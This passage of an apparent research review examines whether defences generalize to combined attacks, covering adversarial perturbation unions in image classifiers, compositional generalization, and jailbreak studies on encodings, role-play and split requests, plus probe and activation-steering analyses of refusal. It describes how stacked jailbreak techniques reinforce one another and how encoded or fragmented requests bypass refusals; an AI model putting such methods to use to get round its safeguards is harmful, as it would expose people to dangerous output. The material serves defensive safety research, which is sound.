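Tramèr and Boneh generated each kind of attack separately during training. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead used a single attack that tried a step of each kind at every stage and kept whichever raised the loss most. Against the union of all three types of noise on CIFAR-10, their classifier was 47.0% accurate, compared with 40.6% for the better of the two earlier methods and at most 27.5% for classifiers trained on one type of noise. But it was less accurate on unperturbed images, at 81.1% compared with 90.2% after training on intermediate noise alone.

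One of the classifiers trained against a single type of perturbation did badly even against that type. It was reasonably resistant to the concentrated-noise attack used in training, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when Maini and colleagues added other ways of searching for concentrated noise. The training had stopped one attack but not the whole type, much as a patch can stop one wording of a jailbreak but not others. Tramèr and Boneh found a related problem on MNIST, where training had made some classifiers' gradients useless to an attacker, but attacks that didn't use gradients still worked.

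Maini and colleagues did not test compositions, and progress on unions has been slow since. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) compared 16 defended classifiers on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and all of them did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to the most suitable of several specialised sub-networks. It scored 18.23% against the same three types of noise on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, compared with 15.21% for the 2019 method. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it scored 39.65%, compared with 35.84%.

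Developers usually have to patch attacks one after another. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes how someone publishes a new attack on a classifier already in use, and its owner must respond quickly without losing the earlier protection. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of such updates in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They took a classifier that already resisted spread noise, trained it briefly on one kind of attack at a time, and recorded the change in robust accuracy against every kind. The changes added up to a net loss of 0.355. Training on noise helped against most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks weakened protection against noise.

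*Elytra* (2025) reports better results with small add-on modules, each trained against one attack. Averaging separately trained modules made the classifier fail, but accuracy stayed high when each new module was trained on top of the earlier, frozen ones. The order of training made almost no difference. But three of the five attacks were standard ways of finding small pixel changes, so these patches probably conflicted less than those Wang and colleagues tested.

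### Six perturbations at full strength

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers on compositions directly. Their attack can change hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees, and add spread noise. Each perturbation keeps its full permitted strength, and the attack searches for the most damaging settings and order. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

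| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on spread noise | Trained on compositions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.2% | 87.0% | 82.1% |
| Hue alone | 81.8% | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Spread noise alone | 0.0% | 53.5% | 46.6% |
| All except noise | 44.2% | 21.3% | 66.6% |
| All six | 0.0% | 3.7% | 21.8% |

Training a classifier against spread noise made it more vulnerable than the ordinary classifier to an attacker who combined the other five perturbations. On ImageNet, a noise-trained classifier's accuracy fell from 38.1% when the attacker changed only hue to 9.0% with five perturbations and 2.8% with all six. A classifier trained on combinations of perturbations had accuracies of 51.0%, 38.9% and 11.8% against the same attacks.

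The perturbations also showed strong synergy relative to the independence baseline. The table compares attack success rates on CIFAR-10 images that each classifier had labelled correctly before the attack:

| Classifier and attack | Independence baseline | Composition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on noise: all except noise | 42% | 75.5% |
| Trained on noise: all six | 65% | 95.8% |
| Trained on compositions: all except noise | 14% | 18.8% |
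| Trained on compositions: all six | 51% | 73.5% |

Training on compositions removed most of the synergy among the five perturbations, but much less of it when noise was added as a sixth. The classifier mislabels 78% of images under all six, so Hsiung and colleagues claim too much when they describe their method as robust to any combination of the attacks.

They also did not train a classifier on the six kinds separately, so the results don't show whether training on compositions was necessary. In a method that takes less computation, they applied random perturbations to images in random order, then ran ordinary adversarial training on those images, starting from a noise-trained classifier. On a second type of network, this raised accuracy against the five combined perturbations from 8.1% to 47.5%. Searching for the most damaging compositions raised it to about 67%, which suggests that these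 may be more useful for training than random ones.

*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) trained networks on seven individual kinds of image corruption and tested them on 160 unseen compositions. Networks built from separate modules tended to do better than networks without them, so a model's structure can affect how well protection carries over to combinations. However, no attacker searched for the most damaging version of each corruption.

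The order of the perturbations mattered too. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained classifier's accuracy was 10.8% when all six were applied in random order and 3.7% when the attacker chose the order. On ImageNet, changing the hue and then adding noise fooled a noise-trained classifier on 72.3% of images, while the reverse order fooled it on 64.6%. Adding noise last worked better than adding it first for all five semantic perturbations, presumably because a later change of colour or angle disturbs noise calculated for the picture before the change. The all-pairs jailbreak study found a similar effect when paraphrasing an encrypted request destroyed the encryption. Order made less difference to the classifier trained on compositions.

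Most of the loss in ordinary accuracy came from training on noise. On CIFAR-10, noise training lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and training on compositions lowered it by another 4.9. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 62.4% with noise training and to 60.0% with training on compositions. On a set of house-number photographs, the classifier trained on compositions reached 93.6%, compared with 90.3% for the one trained on noise.

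### Attacks that nobody trained on

An attacker may also combine known techniques with a new one, so it matters whether training on several known attacks helps against unfamiliar ones. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers and tested them on eight attacks, including simulated fog and snow. They scored each classifier's accuracy under each attack relative to the best they could achieve by training against that attack, which they set to 100.

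A classifier without adversarial training averaged 14.0 across six attacks, which did not include spread or intermediate noise. Training on intermediate noise raised this average to 50.7 but lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten points. Training on both spread and intermediate noise took twice as much computation and raised the average to 50.9. The second attack therefore added almost nothing, although a less similar one might have helped more.

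Training against a stronger version of one attack could reduce protection against others. As Kang and colleagues increased the strength of the spread noise used in training, the score against spread noise rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while the average for the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A method called AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations and uses no attacks, raised that average from 13.2 to 23.2 on another set of classifiers without reducing ordinary accuracy.

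### How far the analogy holds

Image perturbations have measurable sizes, so researchers can choose whether to let a combination be larger than each of its parts. Tramèr and Boneh kept the total size fixed. Hsiung and colleagues did not, so some of the errors in their experiment may have come from distorting the picture more. Text techniques have no common unit of size, so a combination of them can't be held to a fixed total, and jailbreakers normally use each technique in full. Hsiung and colleagues' experiment is therefore closer to combining jailbreaks, but unlike Tramèr and Boneh's, it did not include a classifier trained on the individual kinds of perturbation.

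Image researchers also assume that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, which is only roughly true. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some altered images also fooled people. The assumption fails much more often in text, because stacked jailbreak techniques can garble a request. Results from images may therefore exaggerate how well combined jailbreaks work.

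A chat model can also refuse a request it doesn't understand, whereas these classifiers have to find the right category for every distorted picture. Refusing anything heavily disguised would stop many combinations without the model having to recognise them, but it would also block harmless requests. The image attacks were also much stronger than those in most of the jailbreak studies so far, because the attackers could read the classifier's gradients and tailor the perturbation to each picture, while the jailbreak studies mostly used fixed prompts or templates.

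The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about chat models, but the shared-budget experiment suggests a testable prediction. Protection carried over almost completely between two types of noise and less well between noise and rotation. If language models behave similarly, separate patches should protect better against two persuasion techniques used together than against persuasion combined with encoding.

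## Do models combine refusals as well as they combine skills?

An image classifier only has to resist a combination of perturbations, whereas a chat model also has to understand a combination of disguises before it can give a harmful answer. This takes compositional generalization, the ability to handle new arrangements of familiar parts. For example, a person who learns the made-up verb "dax" can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". Experiments so far suggest that models' understanding often carries over to new combinations further than their refusals do. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests disguised by encoding or by role-play may therefore understand an encoded role-play and answer it.

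### Learning "jump" without learning "jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) created SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for machine translation at the time, and held out different commands in each experiment.

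When they held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of those correctly. It did far worse when the held-out commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on sequences of up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% of longer sequences right. In another experiment, the training data included "jump" only by itself but used other verbs in every kind of command. The best network got only 1.2% of the longer commands with "jump" right, even though the networks had learned "run", "run twice" and "jump".

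The "jump" experiment resembles training a chat model against one jailbreak technique by itself and then testing it on combinations. The networks did much better in the same experiment with "turn left", reaching 90.3% accuracy. They had again seen the phrase only by itself, but the action of turning left was part of the correct answer to many other commands. Adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training data also helped, raising accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks needed to see "jump" in combinations, but only in a small share of the possible ones.

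Networks also had difficulty with familiar words in a new order. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which networks had learned "jump", "around" and "right" from other commands and had to interpret "jump around right". The review reports more signs of systematic generalization than in the original experiments, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned to combine words by rule.

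In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) largely removed the failure by changing the training. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chat models, on many small tasks, and changed what the words meant from task to task. In each task, the network was given a few examples and then had to use a word in a new combination. It couldn't succeed by memorising what "jump" meant, so it had to learn how to combine whatever words it was given. Its error rate on the "jump" test was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. On the "around right" test, the error rate fell from 51.13% to 0.04%.

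The new training did not lower the error rate on longer sequences, which stayed at 100%. A network trained on one kind of new combination may therefore fail completely on another. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a model trained to refuse pairs of techniques might not refuse longer chains.

### Training on pairs and triples of writing skills

Large language models can often combine skills without special training. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether smaller models could learn to do so. Each model had to write a short text on a given topic that showed several skills at once, drawn from a list of 101 that included metaphor, logical fallacies and reasoning about what other people believe. GPT-4 graded the texts, and a text passed only if it showed every required skill, kept to the topic, made sense and stayed within the length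 limit.

The training data consisted of 13,957 texts that GPT-4 had written. About 4,100 showed one skill, 6,300 showed two and 3,600 showed three. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, but the combinations used only the 53 literary and rhetorical ones. The other 48, such as logic and common sense, never appeared in a combination. These are the success rates of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, when it had to combine those 48 skills:

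| Training texts | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| One skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

These rows are similar to the three copies of a model needed to test a patch. Full training improved the success rate by 50 points on pairs and 33 points on triples, while training on single skills improved it by only 15 points and 1 point. If success on each skill had been independent, the model's 87% success rate on single skills would have meant 76% on pairs and 66% on triples. The model fell short of these rates partly because the length limit allowed only one sentence for two skills and two for three.

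Single-skill training helped Mistral 7B more, achieving 16 of 38 points on pairs and 12 of 41 on triples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mistral was already better at combining skills, so it benefited more from learning each one thoroughly. The copies trained on combinations also saw more varied data, which may explain some of their advantage.

Practice with some combinations carried over to others. The models improved at combining skills that they had only seen alone, and at combining four skills after practising with at most three. Training on more complex examples was also more efficient. Training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills, led to a 30% success rate on combinations of three drawn from all the skills, compared with 17% for about 10,000 texts with only one or two skills. If refusals generalized in the same way, a developer could train on a sample of combinations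 and expect some protection against the rest.

More recent experiments use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of giving it texts to imitate. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the model solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six. It also solved puzzles that needed a family of formulas missing from its training.

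These are small models on narrow tasks, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that most earlier analyses of the subject used similarly controlled settings. For larger models, some of the most relevant evidence comes from studies of refusal, which used harmless questions to check whether the models could follow the same disguises.

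### Understanding a disguise without refusing it

A model that combines skills well might understand a disguised request and answer it, which would be a case of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. To test this, researchers must measure both understanding and refusal under the same disguise.

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, did this with an encoding the models had not seen before. Untrained models couldn't use it. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, scored 0% on encoded questions about general knowledge, science and maths, and gave no harmful answers to encoded requests. The researchers then taught models the encoding, either through further training or by putting examples in the prompt. They compared the models' responses to 100 questions from each subject and 100 harmful requests,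 in plain English and in encoded form. An answer counted as harmful only if two language models both classified it as harmful.

In the main experiments, a tenth of the teaching examples were harmful requests in code with harmful answers. This makes the headline results hard to interpret, because those examples also taught the models to comply with harmful requests in code. The harmful rate of GPT-4.1 mini was 13.3% in plain English and 74.3% in code, and that of Gemini 3 Flash was 2.3% and 43.0%. The results with only harmless examples are a better test of whether refusals carry over:

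| Model | Harmful examples | Science score: plain, coded | Harmful answers: plain, coded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 69.7%, 72.7% | 1.7%, 40.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10% | 57.3%, 72.3% | 3.7%, 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% | 89.0%, 90.0% | 13.3%, 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 97%, 99% | 1%, 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 98%, 93% | 0%, 28% |

Llama's ability to answer science questions carried over fully to the code, but many of its refusals did not. Gemini's gap was much smaller without harmful examples, at 10 points instead of about 41. The examples seem to have had the opposite effect on Claude, whose harmful rate in code was 12% with them and 28% without, perhaps because they made the code's purpose more obvious.

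Science questions and harmful requests differ in more than harmfulness, so Li and colleagues also rewrote the 100 harmful requests as harmless ones with the same subject and format. For example, a request about trafficking endangered species became one about protecting them. Four models, all taught with some harmful examples, scored only 0.7 to 4.4 points lower at following the harmless versions in code than in plain English, while their harmful rates rose by 51 to 64 points. The models had therefore not become generally worse at handling this kind of request.

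The gap nearly disappeared in conversations that built up to a harmful request over three turns. With only harmless teaching examples, Llama's rate of harmful responses was 12.7% in plain English and 15.3% in code.

The most useful experiment on patching added refusals to Llama's training. Adding refusals in plain English barely changed the rate of harmful responses to new requests in code, which went from 40.3% to 38.3%. Adding the same refusals in code lowered that rate to 8.3%, and the model's scores on harmless questions stayed about the same.

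Li and colleagues also tested two other kinds of behaviour that developers try to train into models. One test measured sycophancy, meaning how often the model adopted the user's opinion instead of the reference answer. The other gave the model too little information to choose between two people and measured how often it chose the one who fitted a stereotype:

| Model | Sycophantic answers: plain, coded | Stereotyped answers: plain, coded |
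| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0%, 68.7% | 2.0%, 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0%, 70.3% | 7.3%, 28.7% |

Both got worse in code, which suggests that the problem is not limited to refusals. But these tests used only the versions with harmful teaching examples, and confusion could explain part of the change. A model that guessed among the three answers to the stereotype questions would choose the stereotype about a third of the time.

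Some newer systems rejected the code itself. GPT-5.3 Instant gave harmful answers to 1% of the coded requests and usually switched to plain English to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty refusals to the coded prompts, which Li and colleagues attribute to new filters at Anthropic. Blocking the code this way also blocks harmless requests written in it.

The study shows that a model that can follow requests in a disguise won't necessarily refuse harmful requests in that disguise. It applied one disguise at a time, so it doesn't show whether patches for two techniques protect against their combination.

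### When the harmful goal is never stated

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested another kind of combination by breaking each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole goal. Models received the fragments either alone or at random places in a long text, followed by a neutral instruction to put the information together. As a control, the same instruction followed a text that contained the complete request. An answer counted as unsafe only if a judge gave it the highest score on a five-point scale for fulfilling the harmful goal.

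When the goal was stated, the 15 models gave safe answers 100% of the time without extra text and 95% of the time with 64,000 tokens of it. When they had to infer the goal, the figures were 55% and 42%. Models differed widely. With four fragments and no extra text, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 92% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 18%.

The models could usually put the fragments together. When harmless goals were split the same way, gpt-oss-20b worked out the goal 95% to 100% of the time. With four fragments in the longest text, it was right about every harmless goal but gave a safe answer to only 40% of the harmful ones. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern for gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash. These results make a general failure to combine information an unlikely explanation for the unsafe answers, though they can't show whether a model worked out the goal in any particular harmful case.

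The study also includes a small before-and-after comparison of safety training. SafePATH and STAR-1 are two versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that other researchers had trained for safety. The table gives their rates of unsafe answers, along with how often they refused harmless prompts:

| Model | Unsafe, goal stated | Unsafe, goal inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
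| Original | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

Safety training stopped every unsafe answer to stated goals. For inferred goals, it removed about three-quarters of the unsafe answers for SafePATH but only about a third for STAR-1, so testing only stated goals would have made the two models look equally safe. Some of the protection may come from a general tendency to refuse, since both models also refused more than a third of the harmless prompts.

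In the fragment test, the model has to assemble the harmful request from pieces, whereas an encoded role-play contains the whole request, disguised in two ways. Giarrusso and colleagues classify splitting a request as a single technique, and neither version of the model is known to have been patched against it. The results therefore show how far refusals of plain requests carry over to split ones, not whether patches for two techniques protect against the two combined. Both the fragment test and an encoded role-play, though, require the model to work out the harmful goal and refuse on that basis.

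### Can better reasoning see through a combination?

There is a strong argument that combinations will matter less as models get better at reasoning. The model must be able to recover the original request from a disguise, or the attacker won't get a relevant answer. If a model removes the disguises one by one, it arrives at the same plain request however they were combined, and can apply the same rules to it.

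Reasoning-based safety training, which OpenAI used for o1, aims for this result by teaching a model to consider safety rules before it answers. On this view, the failures in code happened because the models answered without first turning the harmful request back into plain language.

One control experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They taught models the code using only harmless examples, then had the models write out each request in plain English before answering. Llama's harmful rate in code fell from 40.3% to 14.3%, and the rate for Gemma 7B, a small Google model, fell from 49.3% to 20.7%. Their scores on harmless coded questions barely changed. Writing out the request brought back many of the refusals without any new refusal training, but Llama's harmful rate in code was still about six times its 2.3% rate in plain English.

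Longer reasoning also helped with fragments. Fu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules. These are its rates of safe answers when it had to infer the goal:

| Extra text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

The reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggests why. With 16,000 tokens of extra text and low reasoning effort, the model failed to recognise the inferred goal as harmful in 72.7% of cases. With high effort, that share fell to 13.0%, safe answers rose from 7% to 76%, and its average reasoning length grew from about 300 characters to 3,900. Longer reasoning probably gave the model more chances to notice that the goal it had inferred was harmful, although Fu and colleagues caution that reading the reasoning can't prove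 this was the cause.

Reasoning without suitable safety training seems to be less effective. With four fragments and no extra text, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, another open reasoning model. But with 64,000 tokens of extra text, gpt-oss-120b's rate fell to 37%, so reasoning about safety rules did not protect it reliably in long texts. Qwen's rate rose to 64%, though this may reflect incomplete answers, which also count as safe.

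*Strong but Brittle* found that more reasoning did not help gpt-oss models against every attack. This is probably because reasoning helps most when the model has missed the harmful goal, and less when it has detected the goal but something else leads it to comply. The two problems occurred together in the fragment test. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b still complied in 10.0% of cases while warning about the harm. In those cases the model had already recognized enough to refuse, so better recognition alone would not have stopped it from complying.

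## What changes inside a model when a technique is new

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. In a small model, each list has several thousand entries. Prompts with something in common, such as a language or a subject, tend to produce similar activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict, for example, whether the model is about to answer a harmful request.

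The evidence points to jailbreak techniques working through partly shared mechanisms. They seem to affect different parts of a model, but many of them weaken the same signal just before the answer begins. The degree of overlap matters because if every technique changed the activations in the same way, correcting that change would also protect against techniques and combinations that nobody had tried, while if each worked through its own mechanism, a patch for one would do little against the others.

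### Probes tested on an unfamiliar technique

The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five small open models. They then used probes to predict whether each attack would succeed, based on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Half of the attacks in the data succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new prompts that used familiar techniques, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

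Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, holding out each attack in turn. Mean accuracy on the unseen attack was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Only a few probes exceeded 80%. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes generalized better to unseen attacks. They conclude that different techniques exploit different features of a prompt.

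A probe can also fail this test simply because its cut-off doesn't suit the new technique. The probe gives each prompt a score and predicts success above a fixed cut-off. If an unfamiliar technique raises all the scores, the probe will predict success every time, even if it still scores the successful prompts higher than the failures. We can't tell such a probe from one that has learned nothing useful by looking at accuracy alone. Some of the tests also included few successes. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best attack worked on only 14% of the 300 requests, so each held-out attack produced at most about 42 successes.

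Another of the team's experiments suggests that the probes had learned something more general. The researchers used the probes to adjust the models' activations during responses to 100 undisguised harmful requests. Pushing the activations towards what the probes associated with failed jailbreaks reduced harmful answers at least as well as a simple round of safety training. Since the probes had learned from disguised requests, some of what they learned must also apply to undisguised ones. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

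Detecting that an attack is present is easier than predicting whether it will succeed. *BASIS* (2026) covers six types of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model has to process, including one combined type. A probe trained on any one type ranked all attacks of every type above clean text. This is one of the few direct tests of a combination, but it only tested whether the probe could detect an attack.

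Clean text can make such a test too easy. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), standard probes had a median ranking score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.87 when the researchers compared each attack with a closely matched clean conversation. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a smaller drop, from 0.998 to 0.918, when probes were tested on datasets held out of their training. It attributes the drop to probes learning the surface features of particular datasets along with the intent behind a prompt. Kirch and colleagues' probes may have had the same problem, in which case some of the differences they found were between prompt styles rather than mechanisms.

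### How safety training separates harmful requests

Probes show what information is present in a model but not how safety training uses it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied this with an artificial language. Each input paired an operation with text to apply it to, and the combination determined whether the input counted as unsafe. Similarly, in ordinary English, asking a model to design a bicycle or describe the history of bombs is acceptable, but asking it to design a bomb is not. The researchers trained small transformers to carry out the operations, then used three safety-training methods to teach them to give an empty answer to unsafe inputs.

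They compared each input's activations with the averages for safe and unsafe inputs:

*τ* = distance from the unsafe average − distance from the safe average

A positive *τ* means the input looks more like a safe one. Safety training moved the two groups apart, especially in the deeper layers, and more effective training methods moved them further apart. The same separation appeared in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

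The training did this through a small change to the model's weights, which strongly affected unsafe inputs and barely affected safe ones. When the researchers made this change larger in a weakly trained model, the model resisted jailbreaks better and still handled safe inputs well.

They also built jailbreaks that imitated the two causes proposed by Wei and colleagues. For competing objectives, the input combined a safe request with an unsafe one. For mismatched generalization, the input used a symbol that the model could interpret but that was absent from safety training, although an equivalent symbol had been included. Under one training method, success rates ranged from 31.5% to 97.2%. The more successful types of attack produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, and the change made by safety training had little effect on them, so the model processed these attacks much as it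 would a harmless instruction.

This suggests how a combination might get past patches for its parts. As an invented example, suppose a disguise has to move a request 60% of the way from the unsafe group to the safe one before the model answers. Role-play and encoding each move it 40% of the way, so each fails alone. If the movements add up, the two together reach 80% and succeed. Jain and colleagues analyse their types of attack separately, so whether such movements add up is unknown. If they do, the same shared mechanism that allows one patch to cover many techniques also allows several weak techniques to reinforce each other.

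### One correction that stops many techniques

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, present the strongest evidence for a shared mechanism. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on four open chat models and selected the types that worked well. For each selected type, they subtracted a model's average activations on the plain requests from its average activations on the disguised ones. They call this difference a jailbreak vector, and it describes how the disguise changes the activations.

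They then took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted one of these vectors from the activations while the model answered. They tested each vector on many types of jailbreak. The success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14% on average, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57% to 71% of the attacks working, so disrupting the activations doesn't by itself explain the drop. Adding a jailbreak vector to a plain harmful request produced harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

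The vectors also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. But we would expect roughly this result even from techniques that have nothing in common. Let *a* and *b* be the average activations under two techniques and *p* the average for plain requests, leaving out whatever all three share. The two jailbreak vectors are *a* − *p* and *b* − *p*. If *a*, *b* and *p* are unrelated and equally long, the similarity is:

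(*a* − *p*) · (*b* − *p*) / (|*a* − *p*| |*b* − *p*|) = |*p*|² / (2|*p*|²) = 0.5

The vectors are similar only because both subtract the same *p*, the state in which the model refuses. Subtracting either vector from a jailbreak therefore adds some of *p* back. The experiment shows that restoring this state stops many kinds of jailbreak, which is useful to a developer, but not that the jailbreaks all removed it in the same way. The result is thus compatible with Kirch and colleagues' finding that probes carry over poorly.

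Ball et al. also left out the strongest encodings from the 2023 attacks. Encoding contributed much of the gain in the combinations that Wei et al. and Yoosuf et al. tested, so the evidence for a common correction doesn't cover the techniques for which it would matter most.

Other work finds partial overlap between techniques. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that, across three quite different methods, models pay less attention to the harmful request as an attack becomes more effective. An expert using *NeuroBreak* (2025), a tool for tracing jailbreaks through a model, concluded that some families of attack share a pathway while rewritten requests follow another.

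Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that each successful jailbreak may need its own explanation. Their method compares a jailbreak with a plain version of the same request, which the model refuses. It copies the plain request's activations into the jailbreak's, one concept and one token at a time, until the model refuses the jailbreak too. On a Llama model, this took six changes on average, while earlier methods generally failed even after 20. The faults may therefore be small but specific to each prompt. The method diagnoses jailbreaks rather than patching them, because a developer who sees only the disguised request has no plain version to copy from.

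A jailbreak that works on one model often works on another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that, across 20 open models and 33 attacks, such transfer was more common between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more alike and increased transfer. Some weaknesses therefore seem to come from how models represent language in general, and not only from gaps in safety training.

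Persona jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than ciphers did. The paper infers that ciphers exploit quirks of individual models, but some models may have been unable to read the ciphers, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was in 2023. The study compares the same attack on different models, so it is only indirect evidence about whether different attacks share a mechanism within one model.

### Recognising harm without refusing

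A jailbreak could work by keeping the model from recognising a request as harmful, or by stopping it from refusing a request it has recognised as harmful. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers across five model families.

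Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the stage at which role-play jailbreaks take effect. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured the difference between the two groups' average activations. They did this at the words of the request and again at the tokens that introduce the model's answer. If *r* is the difference without role-play and *δ* is the difference with it, the score is approximately:

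(*δ* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A score of 1 means the difference between harmful and harmless requests is as strong as it was without role-play, and a score near 0 means little of it remains in the original direction. When role-play had overturned a refusal, the score in the deeper layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. A second set of requests showed the same pattern.

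The models therefore failed mainly at refusing. They still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while processing them, but the distinction had mostly faded by the time they began to answer. Part of this result was unavoidable, however, because these models process text from left to right, and instructions placed after the request cannot change the activations at the request itself.

Changing the activations at the start of the answer affected whether the model refused. Putting back the missing difference restored refusals in up to 100% of cases, and removing it from undisguised harmful requests stopped refusals in up to 96.8%. The researchers calculated and tested these changes on the same requests, so the percentages would probably be lower for new ones.

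These results also help to explain an odd finding in the earlier work by Ball and colleagues. Most successful jailbreaks reduced the model's perception of harm, but the size of the reduction did not match the success rate. One persona attack worked on 97% of requests to a Qwen model while reducing perceived harm relatively little. Ball and colleagues measured perceived harm at the end of the prompt, close to where Chowdhury and colleagues saw the refusal signal fade, so some of the apparent failure to recognise harm may have been a failure to refuse. A measure based on the whole prompt showed smaller reductions in three of the four models.

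### What happens when techniques are combined

The eight-way role-play test by Chowdhury and colleagues also provides some of the most direct evidence on combinations. The table gives the average rates of harmful answers for three of their models, along with the independence baseline calculated from those averages:

| Parts of the role-play | Harmful answers | Independence baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
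| None | 13.9% | – |
| Persona | 17.7% | – |
| Scenario | 19.3% | – |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | – |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 34% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 39% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 41% |
| All three | 80.2% | 51% |

Every combination exceeded its baseline by at least 11 percentage points. The baseline is also inflated, because it counts the 13.9% of requests that succeeded without any disguise once for each part of the combination. The persona raised the success rate by 3.7 points on its own but by 31.2 points when added to the scenario. A developer who tested the persona by itself might have decided that it didn't need a patch.

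The researchers then tried to undo the scenario's effect at the start of the answer, using new requests. They calculated a separate correction for each model and each combination. These are the changes in harmful answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Scenario and closing instructions | All three parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | −14.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | −68.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 | −10.1 |
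| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +0.4 |

On three of the four models, the correction had a much smaller effect when the persona was present, even though the researchers had calculated it for that combination. Part of this gap is expected because the scenario adds about 39 points to the closing instructions alone but only 29 when the persona is also present, leaving less for the correction to remove. The rest suggests that the persona can keep a jailbreak working even after the correction reduces the scenario's effect.

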